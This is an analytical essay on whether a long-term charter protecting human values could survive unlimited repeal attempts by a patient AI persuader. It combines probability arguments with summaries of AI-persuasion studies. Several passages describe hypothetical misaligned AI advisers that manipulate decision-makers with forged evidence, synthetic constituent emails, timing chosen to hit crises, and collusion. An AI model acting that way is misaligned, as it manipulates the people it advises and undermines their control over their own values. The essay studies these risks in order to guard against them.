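# Can a Self-Imposed Commitment Survive Unlimited Attempts to Argue It Away?

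## Self-imposed commitments and AI advisers who can argue against them

A self-imposed commitment is a rule that a person or society places on its own later decisions and intends to be hard to undo. Examples include a gambler signing a casino's exclusion list and a country requiring a two-thirds majority to change certain articles of its constitution. Such a rule lasts only as long as the people who can undo it choose not to, so someone could argue them into undoing it. Human opponents of a rule tire, run out of money or die. An artificial intelligence (AI) that argued better than any human, and could continue for centuries, might have none of these limits. Whether a commitment could survive such an AI is a question about probability and psychology as much as about law.

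The question matters most for a proposal about humanity's distant future, the long reflection.

### The long reflection

The moral philosopher William MacAskill introduced the idea in interviews in 2018. He began with past moral errors. Aristotle took ethics as seriously as anyone has and still defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today very likely hold views their descendants will find just as bad. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he distinguished making an AI system do what people want from working out what is right. He argued that finding out what society wants cannot settle what is right, because a few hundred years ago "society" would have meant white men.

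MacAskill proposed postponing the hard question and setting aside time to answer it. Humanity would first cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then spend 10,000 years (or perhaps a million, as he said in another interview) working out what is worth wanting before it did anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. He said that for a civilisation that may last billions of years, this is like the few minutes a person should spend thinking about which career to choose.

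Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, an essay on the book, describes the three phases of his strategy. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of losing its long-term potential is low and stays low. It then holds the Long Reflection, and finally sets about achieving that potential. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord about people who at last have "room to breathe" and can take their time considering what they truly desire.

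In a reply beneath *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, Ord compared this reflection to the last three thousand years of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, a messy process without a formal structure. He thought it should ideally run for thousands of years more. He added that it would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or spreading humanity across the galaxy. The proposal is often misread as a freeze on all technology until the philosophers have finished.

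So the long reflection depends on restraint. While ordinary life and medical progress continue, something has to stop people from making a few irreversible choices. If no outside power does, they have to bind themselves.

The plan included a role for AI from the start. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell a clever machine to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over gradually across a very long period. Ord would rather develop narrower and safer tools, with Wikipedia and theorem provers as models. In an interview recorded in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, MacAskill said he expected that in practice people would hand over more and more of their decisions and trust their AI advisers more over time. He noted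 that a handful of companies currently decide how those systems use their discretion.

Some thinkers now expect the long reflection to take months rather than MacAskill's 10,000 years, because they assume that AI will do most of the reflecting. Stefan Torges traces this change in *How Long Is the Long Reflection?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He thinks the assumption fails to separate learning facts from coming to value different things. Learning facts can go at machine speed, and people will have good reason to defer to systems with a record of being right, but people cannot come to value different things that quickly. An adviser may report that a person would, after longer reflection, want to fill the world with a particular crystal, but hearing this will not make the person want the crystal. An AI system can help change what someone values only as a mentor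 or a friend does, by encouraging, warning and inspiring, and that role also makes it well placed to lead them astray.

### When advice becomes steering

Torges accepts that people would have to learn to tell influence that serves them from influence that undermines them, and holds that they can't do this by looking at the results. If an adviser changes someone's values, that person will judge the change by the new values and approve of it. People would therefore have to judge the influence by the means the adviser used and the quality of the relationship. An audit of the AI system might help, but someone would then have to judge the audit.

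Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has explained why the line is hard to draw. He divides much of what people do into deliberation (thinking, learning, talking and settling disagreements) and competition (the race for money, votes or military advantage). He hopes to separate the two, so that the result of people's deliberation does not depend on who is winning the competition. In his example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, let AI systems compete for them and keep them safe while they take their time working out what they want.

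Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into this division because it belongs on both sides. Alice cannot deliberate well without hearing from Bob, who knows things she does not and may have found a good argument for a view she has dismissed. But Bob gains if Alice comes to agree with him, so he has a motive to filter what he tells her, mislead her or play on her fears. Each also has a motive to become cleverer faster than the other. Christiano saw no clean answer. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but they would then learn nothing from each other. They could agree early on to avoid manipulation, if they could also agree on what counts as manipulation.

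Even an obedient AI adviser can threaten commitments, because if Bob asks it to argue Alice out of hers, it will try. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, suggests that the larger danger lies in a world that has solved alignment in the narrow sense but whose people are still not good enough at philosophy to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection.

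Dai disputes an assumption behind the word "reflection", that people have mainly lacked time to think, and lists eight flaws that time alone would not fix. For example, people have no workable moral framework, and they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without noticing how bad. They are also easy to manipulate, and can go astray without being manipulated, through flattery, hero worship or philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible. Dai's examples of such arguments are Objectivism, the philosophy of Ayn Rand, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. With these flaws, people given centuries more to think would also have more time to be talked into something.

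Parts of the list rest on thin evidence. Dai cites the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of philosophical overconfidence, but one commenter replied that it looked more like fraud with bad incentives. The charge of manipulability does not depend on that case, and another commenter illustrated it with a thought experiment. Someone tries to factor an enormous number and after a century has found only 2 and 7. A helper supplies another factor, which the person checks and finds correct. The helper then hypnotizes the person with a pocket watch, and the person wakes up grateful and certain that the answer is 2 × 2, feeling both times that they have learned something. A reader objected that factoring has a right answer whatever method one uses, while for values there may be no right answer beyond the outcome of a process one endorses. If so, it is even harder to say when an adviser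 has cheated.

Ord agreed with most of Dai's diagnosis and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but they disagree about the order. Ord would deal with the worst dangers first and then reflect, while Dai doubts that anyone can secure the process while people remain so easy to derail. Ord replies that traps should move slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. That fits the traps of the past, creeds that took generations to spread, better than it fits an adviser that can talk to everybody at once. Dai has guessed that bad deliberation would destroy easily more than half of the future's value, and Christiano has guessed about a fifth.

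### A charter for 500 years

Suppose a society heeds these warnings and adopts a charter that forbids any irreversible change to human values for 500 years. The charter names an assembly that can repeal it. It would prohibit, for example, editing the capacity for grief out of every future child, or handing the world to a machine that enforces one moral theory forever. People could still change their minds, convert, campaign, and raise their children in ways that shock older generations.

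The drafters let the assembly repeal the charter because they may be wrong. One of Dai's commenters raised the idea of tying the future to humanity's values as of 2026, reasoning that if nearly everyone came to want what people now hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. But the commenter also recognised that past civilisations, given the chance, would probably have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. The charter reduces the danger of locking in mistaken values by protecting the ability to go back, whatever people currently believe, and by allowing its own repeal, though repeal is also what a persuader would aim for.

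A persuader is whoever tries to bring about repeal by argument or influence, usually an AI adviser or someone using one. A repeal is any decision that ends the charter's force. The most open kind is abolition, in which the assembly votes to strike the charter out. Amendment keeps the charter and removes what it did, for instance by cutting the 500 years to 50, or by exempting any change that a panel of AI advisers endorses. (An amendment that lengthened the term would not be a repeal.)

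Reinterpretation is the hardest kind of repeal to notice, because the commitment's wording stays the same and nobody proposes repealing it. The assembly might accept that a brain alteration is "reversible" because the old design is archived. Or it might accept that "human values" means the values people would hold after ideal reflection. An adviser that has simulated this reflection could then present a total change of values as no change. Torges's argument about the crystal is a reply to that move, since what a wiser, simulated self would value is not what the person values now.

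### Attempts, successes and persuaders

An attempt is one occasion on which someone asks the assembly to repeal the charter, or tries to influence it to do so. A campaign leading up to a single decision counts as one attempt, however many speeches and private conversations it includes. An attempt doesn't require a vote, so a legal briefing that encourages members to read "irreversible" more loosely is an attempt even if they dismiss the suggestion and move on to the next item.

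An attempt succeeds when the assembly repeals the charter through its own procedure. Persuading a third of the members when the procedure requires half is a failure, though it may make the next attempt more likely to succeed. A repeal counts as a success whether the winning argument was sound and the charter a mistake, or the argument was a clever fraud.

A patient persuader keeps trying for as long as the charter stands and the rules allow, despite failure or delay. Patience is separate from skill. A religious order or a political dynasty could have a good deal of it, but an AI system comes by it more easily because it does not age and a successor can inherit its aim. Patience also lowers what any single conversation has to achieve. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuader need not convince people permanently in one conversation. It only needs them to trust it above other sources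 and return to it before the effect wears off.

A superhuman persuader succeeds more often than the best human persuaders would with the same audience, time and information. The essay gives a concrete test for what it calls highly competent persuasion. A person from a present-day industrial society talks to an AI system for as long as they like, after being warned that it may lie and can fake videos and images. The system passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it more than other sources and would keep choosing it over them for the next few days.

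The same essay describes a weaker grade of persuasion, in which an assistant proves reliable on everyday questions whose answers the user can check. The user then begins to rely on it for questions they can't check, and lets it filter the news. An adviser to the assembly would have the same opportunity to gain influence simply by doing its job well. Neither grade amounts to mind control, since a persuader could outperform every human rival and still usually fail to persuade members who were on their guard.

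Persuasion works through what the members believe and want, and it includes lies, flattery and forged evidence as well as honest argument. Coercion leaves the members' opinion of the charter unchanged but threatens harm if they act on it, for example by cutting off a city's power unless the assembly votes for repeal. Bypassing the assembly requires no decision from it, because someone builds the forbidden machine in secret, falsifies the vote count or has surgeons alter the members' brains. Guards, courts and secure voting systems defend against coercion and bypassing, and a charter that could withstand every argument might still fall to a coup. But those defences do nothing against persuasion, which can make the assembly want to repeal the charter even when every member is free and every vote is counted honestly.

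Over 500 years, a persuader has to win only once. The assembly has to hold out every time.

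## Why repeated attempts are said to make repeal near certain

Early on 12 October 1984, a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) had hidden it there weeks before. It killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. Ten days later, the Home Secretary told Parliament that the purpose was to kill most of the Cabinet (Hansard, 1984). In a statement that TheJournal.ie reprints, the IRA conceded that it had been unlucky that day but told Thatcher that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky every time.

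The case against the 500-year charter puts arguments in place of bombs. It has four premises:

1. Attempts are unlimited. The persuader can keep trying for as long as the charter stands.
2. The chance per attempt has a floor. The chance per attempt is the probability that an attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. A floor is a fixed positive number, however small, below which that chance never falls.
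3. One success is final. After a final repeal, nobody can ever restore the charter.
4. Failure costs the persuader nothing. It loses no money, credibility or access to the assembly, and can start again the next day.

If attempts are unlimited and the chance of success on each never falls below some fixed level above zero, repeal will come sooner or later. Because repeal is final, a single one is a disaster rather than an interruption. The calculation doesn't depend on failed attempts carrying no penalty, but the lack of a penalty is the main reason to believe that the attempts won't run out and that the chance of success won't sink.

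### How small chances add up

In the simplest case every attempt has the same chance of success, p. The charter survives one attempt with probability 1 − p, two attempts with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of the n attempts succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of bringing repeal. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 99% at the 459th. If p is 0.1%, reaching 99% takes 4,603 attempts. So making the assembly ten times harder to persuade only makes the persuader's job about ten times longer.

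Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, used the same reasoning against nuclear deterrence in his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*. He compared deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone playing with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone playing with six chambers. But a person who pulls the trigger every day has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, and will eventually die of it. Hellman concluded that halving the world's arsenals would only delay the war, and that people had to stop pulling the trigger.

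The formula cannot give a date without a value for p, and writers on nuclear war have often been careless about this. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recalls that the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow announced in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty. Even a 99% chance of war in ten years would require a yearly chance of about 37%, and Snow had no good evidence for anything so high. The same article states that a 1% risk every 40 years grows to 99% after 8,000 years. But 8,000 years is 200 such periods, for which the formula gives 87%, and reaching 99% would take more than 18,000 years.

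If the charter faced one repeal attempt a year, each with a 1% chance of success, repeal would be 99.3% likely within its 500 years. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance, repeal would be 39% likely, which is a bad risk for a society to take with its values but far from near certainty.

### Attempts that affect one another

Multiplying the same probability again and again seems to treat the attempts as independent, like coin tosses. The Strategist objects to the nuclear version of the argument on this ground. It argues that in human affairs one event changes the odds of the next, and that war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. A failed repeal campaign would also change an assembly. Its members might have better replies ready, or a third of them might be half convinced.

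The attempts don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because the chance of repeal at each attempt is conditional on the earlier attempts having failed. The charter's chance of surviving three attempts is the chance that it survives the first, times the chance that it survives the second given that it survived the first, times the chance that it survives the third given that it survived both. If the chance of repeal is at least p at every step, each factor is at most 1 − p, so the charter's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ.

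Nedanovski, Nenov and Pilev (2026), in *On the Probability of First Success in Differential Evolution*, prove the result in this form. They could not assume independence because each step of the computer search method they study depends on what it has already tried. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a related bound on waiting time. If the chance of success on each attempt is at least p, whatever has happened so far, the expected wait is at most 1/p attempts. With a floor of 0.1%, then, repeal takes at most 1,000 attempts on average, whatever the assembly learns from earlier ones.

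Dependence between attempts can remove the minimum chance of success per attempt. Suppose that one assembly in a hundred has a blind spot for a certain argument and would give way on first hearing it, while the other ninety-nine would never give way. Before the first attempt, every attempt with that argument has a 1% chance of working, and putting this number into the formula gives a 63% chance of repeal within 100 attempts. But one failure shows that the assembly does not have the blind spot, so the chance per attempt drops to zero. The total risk from that argument therefore stays at 1%, however many times it is repeated.

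The example of 1963 therefore shows why it matters whether the yearly danger of war has a floor above zero. If a near miss cuts that danger from 1% to 0.1% and it never falls further, war still comes eventually, but if later near misses keep cutting it, war may never come.

Mike Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, a note on why populations die out, showed that the argument works under a weaker condition than a minimum chance of success for every attempt. It is enough that, as long as the charter stands, the chance of its falling at *some* later time stays above a fixed positive number e. This condition can hold even if the persuader makes 10,000 hopeless attempts between two promising ones. Steel describes the result as a simple version of Murphy's Law. To prove it, let R be the probability that repeal ever happens, and let r be the probability that it has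 happened by now. If it has not, which has probability 1 − r, it still happens later with probability at least e. Hence R is at least r + e(1 − r). As time passes, r approaches R, so R must be at least R + e(1 − R), which is possible only if R equals 1.

The result implies that if the charter has any chance of standing forever, the chance that it will ever be repealed must shrink towards zero the longer it stands.

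### When the chance keeps falling

If the chance of repeal per attempt has no floor, the charter's long-run survival depends on the sum of those chances. The total risk of repeal can never exceed this sum, so if the sum is small, the charter is likely to survive however many attempts are made. More generally, the probability of surviving forever is the infinite product of the probabilities of surviving each attempt. By the theory of infinite products, as long as no single attempt is certain to succeed, this probability is above zero if the chances of repeal have a finite sum and zero if their sum grows without limit.

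The Borel–Cantelli lemma makes the same distinction for events that can happen more than once. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, only finitely many of the events will happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, infinitely many will. Repeal needs only one success, and the probability for each attempt is already calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones failed, so an infinite sum makes repeal certain even if the attempts are not independent.

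If the k-th attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.01/k², the chance is 1% on the first attempt, 0.25% on the second, 0.11% on the third and 0.01% on the tenth. Over unlimited attempts, these chances add up to about 1.64%, so the chance that any of them ever succeeds is below 1.7%. The first attempt accounts for more than half of that risk.

In the second example, the k-th attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.01/k. The chances run 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. Repeal is therefore certain in the limit, but its probability after a million attempts is only 13%. Nedanovski and colleagues derive an upper bound of (n + 1)^(−0.01) on the charter's chance of surviving n attempts, which falls to one half when n is about 10³⁰. A persuader making one attempt every second would need more than a trillion times the present age of the universe to reach even odds.

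Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found the same dividing line when they asked whether anything could live forever. A risk that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, adds up without limit, while a risk that falls as any higher power of 1/t does not. They also showed that something with a constant risk of destruction could have a chance of surviving forever if it kept copies of itself whose risks were independent. The number of copies would need to grow only very slowly, as the logarithm of time. The scheme would fail if the risk of losing all the copies at once never faded towards zero.

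The chance may also fall by a fixed proportion each time. *What is existential security* quotes an example from *The Precipice* about human extinction. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. The Strategist quotes a similar calculation about nuclear war by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. He started from 1% and cut the risk each year to 80% of the year before, which gave a total of 5% for all time. Even if people halved the risk every year, it would never reach zero, as campaigners sometimes warn, but yearly risks starting at 1% would add up to only 2%.

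The table compares these patterns for a charter that faces a 1% chance at the first attempt.

| Chance per attempt | Repeal within 100 attempts | Repeal within 1,000 attempts | Repeal ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Certain |
| 0.01/k at the k-th attempt | 5% | 7% | Certain |
| Falls by a hundredth of its value each time | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
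| Falls by a fifth each time | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.01/k² at the k-th attempt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A charter that is certain to be repealed eventually can be much safer over 1,000 attempts than one that might stand forever. If the kth attempt has a 0.01/k chance of success, repeal is inevitable, yet the risk over the first 1,000 attempts is only 7%. If the chance instead starts at 1% and falls by a hundredth of its value with each attempt, the charter has a 37% chance of standing forever, but the risk over the same 1,000 attempts is 63%. For a society that wants its charter to last 500 years, how fast the chance falls over the first few hundred attempts matters far more than whether repeal is eventually certain, and only experiments on persuasion can show whether the chance falls at all.

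### When nobody knows the chance

No one has observed an assembly facing a superhuman persuader over centuries, so no one knows p. The drafters would have to use credences (degrees of belief) about p instead, which changes the numbers a good deal.

If the drafters are 90% confident that p is exactly zero, perhaps because they think the members would refuse whatever anyone told them, their estimate of the charter's survival can never fall below 90%, even if repeal is inevitable in the other 10% of cases. But if they only meant that p is tiny, say one in a million, enough attempts would make repeal nearly certain in that 90% of cases too.

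Drafters who think p could have any value from 0 to 1, but that smaller values are more likely, could use a Beta(1,99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and puts most of the probability near zero. Someone who at first thought every value of p equally likely, and then saw 98 attempts fail, should arrive at this same distribution. Under it, the charter's probability of surviving n attempts is 99/(99 + n), which is 9% after 1,000 attempts. If p were known to be exactly 1%, that probability would be 0.004%, about two thousand times lower. Repeal becomes 99% likely after 9,801 attempts under the Beta distribution, compared with 459 if p is known to be 1%.

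The two cases differ even though the average chance of repeal on the first attempt is 1% in both. Among a thousand societies with charters of varying strength, the weak charters fall early. Those still standing after many attempts are mostly strong, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed against them. Similar reasoning applies to what drafters should believe about a single charter of unknown strength. Each failed attempt is evidence that the charter was strong all along, and after 1,000 failures the drafters should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at one in 1,100.

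Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces this pattern to an urn problem of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time, such as books in print, to last much longer. Ord showed that a constant hazard of unknown size is enough to produce the effect, although people usually attribute it to a hazard that declines with age. If every value of the hazard up to some maximum is equally likely, the chance of surviving to time t eventually falls in proportion to 1/t rather than exponentially. Ord stresses that the observer learns about the object as it survives, without the object becoming any sturdier.

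That should make the 9% less comforting to the drafters. Their uncertainty about p doesn't change its actual value, so it doesn't protect the charter. Unless they give some credence to p being exactly zero, they must still expect repeal eventually.

Ord also found limits to the effect. If people know that the hazard is above some positive number, survival eventually goes back to falling exponentially. This is the floor again, and it is a strong premise because the argument's defenders have to know that p is above some particular number, not just suspect that it is above zero. The effect persists if the hazard grows as a power of time, but disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age. If AI systems became more persuasive by a fixed percentage every year, a long record of failed attempts would at some point stop being reassuring. A record of withstanding human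 campaigners would be weak evidence from the start that a commitment could withstand AI systems.

### What patience adds and an end date removes

The most obvious effect of patience is that it allows more attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, trying every month instead of once a year raises the risk of repeal over 500 years from 39% to above 99%. But extra attempts raise the total risk only if they bring something new, such as a fresh argument, another audience or a change in circumstances. If someone splits a year-long campaign with a 1% chance of success into twelve monthly attempts and changes nothing else, each month has a chance of about 0.08% and the chance for the year is still 1%.

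Two forum essays suggest where an AI system might find such material. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a persuader that works through human allies. Like an investor with a portfolio, it backs many, expects most to fail, and gives more support to those who make progress. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, from 2026, describes an AI adviser that wants to turn a busy politician against a trusted aide. Over a month, the politician gets the same message from the adviser, a chief of staff, a think-tank report written with AI help, and many constituents' emails, some of them synthetic. Because these messages all lead up to one decision, they count as one attempt with a higher chance of success, and another attempt can follow the next month.

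The scenario is invented and deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that nobody has taken precautions and that AI systems may collude. According to the essay, such a system could talk most people into something slightly crazy, but probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

A patient persuader can also choose when to try. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success in an ordinary year but 5% in a crisis, such as a war or a financial panic, and that one year in fifty is a crisis. A persuader limited to ten attempts in 500 years would have about a 2% chance of succeeding if it made them at random times, and a 40% chance if it saved them for the ten crises. It would have to recognise each crisis when it came, which is probably easy. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a limit on attempts does less against a persuader that is willing to wait.

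Turnover can also raise the risk, because members who have seen through an argument eventually retire or die, and their replacements may not have heard it. An argument that works on one assembly in a hundred has a 1% chance of persuading a single, unchanging assembly, however often it is repeated. If the whole membership changes every 20 years, the persuader meets 25 assemblies in the charter's lifetime, and the risk rises to 22% if their blind spots are unrelated. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that religions win few adult converts and have grown mostly through births and conquest. A persuader that cannot change the members' minds may likewise do better with their successors. The persuader's converts also retire, however, so a campaign that builds support slowly could lose it just as slowly.

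The claim that repeal is certain depends on an infinite future, which a fixed end date removes. Hellman objected that the larger revolver only delays death, but the charter only needs a delay of more than 500 years. Its total risk of repeal is at most the number of attempts times the highest chance of success for any one attempt, so the chance per attempt need not keep falling if it is small enough. To keep the total under 10%, a charter that faces one attempt a year needs a chance per attempt of no more than about one in 4,700. If it faces one a month, the figure is about one in 57,000. *What is existential security* makes the same point with a much longer period: a constant yearly extinction risk of one in 100 trillion adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

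The assembly can move an end date. An end date also lets a patient persuader get what it wants by waiting for the charter to expire instead of persuading people to repeal it. This does no harm if people have used the 500 years to work out what they value, but if they have spent that time listening to the persuader, the irreversible change may come in year 501.

### Which premises the drafters can change

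Whether the chance of repeal per attempt stays above some fixed minimum greater than zero depends on how people respond to the hundredth argument for something they have refused ninety-nine times. That is an empirical question, so it can't be settled by adding a clause to a charter.

Whether a failed attempt harms the attacker is also partly an empirical question, and the Brighton bombing suggests that it can. Police caught the man who had hidden the bomb, and he went to prison. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* judges that the IRA could regard the operation as a bungled failure, except as a warning of what it could do. According to state papers cited by TheJournal.ie, the attack also nearly derailed the peace process of the 1980s. It made Thatcher less willing to negotiate, and she wrote that the talks must go very slowly or stop, because otherwise she would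 seem to have given in to bombs. She stayed in office for another six years, and the IRA never killed her.

Hellman illustrates why the losses from failed attempts matter with a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss. The gambler is sure to end up a dollar ahead, provided that the money never runs out, but thirty losses in a row, starting from one dollar, would cost more than a billion dollars. A persuader's losses are in credibility rather than money. An adviser that the assembly catches forging evidence may never get another hearing, while one that makes an honest case and loses can probably come back next year. The drafters can make failure more damaging to the persuader, for instance by dismissing any adviser they catch deceiving the assembly, but they can't make the members notice the deception.

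The charter can cap how many formal proposals the assembly will hear, but private conversations and gradual reinterpretation are harder to count. The drafters could also make repeal reversible by letting a later assembly restore the charter. But if people had edited grief out of every child born in the meantime, restoring the charter would not undo those edits.

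## Whether people grow easier or harder to persuade

Whether the chance that an attempt succeeds stays above some minimum depends on whether people grow harder to persuade each time they reject an argument or each hearing wears them down a little. Nobody has tested this by putting one question to the same people hundreds of times. But researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's views and how long the change lasts, and psychologists have published experiments on repetition since 1977.

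### How far one conversation moves people

AI systems already persuade people better than skilled humans do in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human persuader or a leading AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each class of human persuader shifted people's ratings, beyond any shift in the control group.

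| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Online workers in the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
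| Coached elite debaters (43) | The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point after it, which could have been chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

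The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to a debater's speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The more claims a persuader made, the further people moved, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were very bad at noticing which partners had told them falsehoods. Drafters of a charter could make some use of this, because the length of a submission is easier to regulate than its quality, but even with the limits the AI argued as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

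In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that current models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

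These are average shifts in opinion, but the chance of repeal also depends on how many members switch sides. Among people who opposed a stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. If all the members of a 100-seat assembly opposed repeal, and each independently had a 48% chance of switching, a simple majority would favor repeal about three times in ten. Members who had sworn to protect a charter would surely be harder to move than paid survey participants discussing a policy, but these results give no reason to think that the chance of repeal on a first attempt must be tiny.

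### How long the change lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the three policy experiments to rate the same stances again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

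Earlier studies that followed up sooner found that more of the persuasive effect remained. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes election experiments in which about a third of the shift remained some weeks later. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for Forethought, cites a 2024 study in which conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction still present two months later.

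Fading hardly matters if a persuader needs to win a vote on a particular day. It can talk to the members the evening before, so that they vote while the effect is near its peak. If the repeal is final, it will stand even if they regret it ten months later. Fading is a much bigger obstacle to a persuader that has to build support gradually, such as by winning over a third of the assembly this year and keeping them while it works on the rest.

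How much this fading hinders a persuader depends on how often they can return. Suppose that each conversation added 12.9 points and that the gain shrank by the same proportion each month, leaving 1.9 points after ten months. With one conversation a year, support would never rise more than about 14 points above its starting level. With one a month, it would eventually reach about 74 points above. This calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, so it is not a forecast, but it shows why the effect of repeated conversations matters.

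Fading can also work against the charter. If the persuasion and the lessons of the last debate both wear off within a year, the assembly is about as easy to persuade at each annual attempt as it was at the one before. The chance that an attempt succeeds then stays about constant, so it has a floor. For the chance to keep falling, the members have to retain something from each failed attempt, such as a good written reply or a lower opinion of the adviser.

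### Returning to the same people

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with an AI model once a week for four weeks. After each session they rated the strength of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. People who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way, and those who moved tended to move only to a neighbouring part of the scale.

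Participants' convictions mostly did not weaken from week to week, which suggests that repetition did not wear them down. But there were only four sessions, and Carrillo and colleagues describe no control group that could separate firm conviction from a habit of giving the same answer. The website also prompted participants to challenge the AI's claims early in each conversation, which someone trying to persuade them would be unlikely to do.

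*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that people grew harder for an AI to persuade. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began about 13 points more persuasive than paid human persuaders, but its persuasiveness fell by about one point with each question, while that of the human persuaders did not fall.

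Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and so presumably realised that it was unreliable. They then followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference.

This is the best evidence that failed attempts can make later ones less likely to succeed. In the trend that Liu and colleagues report, people followed Claude to a wrong answer about 53% of the time at the start of the quiz and 39% at the end. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% wrong, so Claude was still misleading some people after ten questions. Because each question was different, the quiz measured growing distrust of a persuader. People might tire of a single repeated argument faster or more slowly.

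Within a single conversation, the gains from further argument seem to shrink quickly. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that people's acceptance of an AI's case rose after the first of five turns, but in the control condition it did not rise significantly from the third turn to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth. In other conditions, a second AI agent acted as a fellow listener, and people's acceptance rose immediately when that agent said it was persuaded. When a persuader's arguments have stopped working, making someone else appear to agree may therefore work better than arguing further.

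### Hearing a claim again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This could give a persuader a reason to repeat a claim that has already failed.

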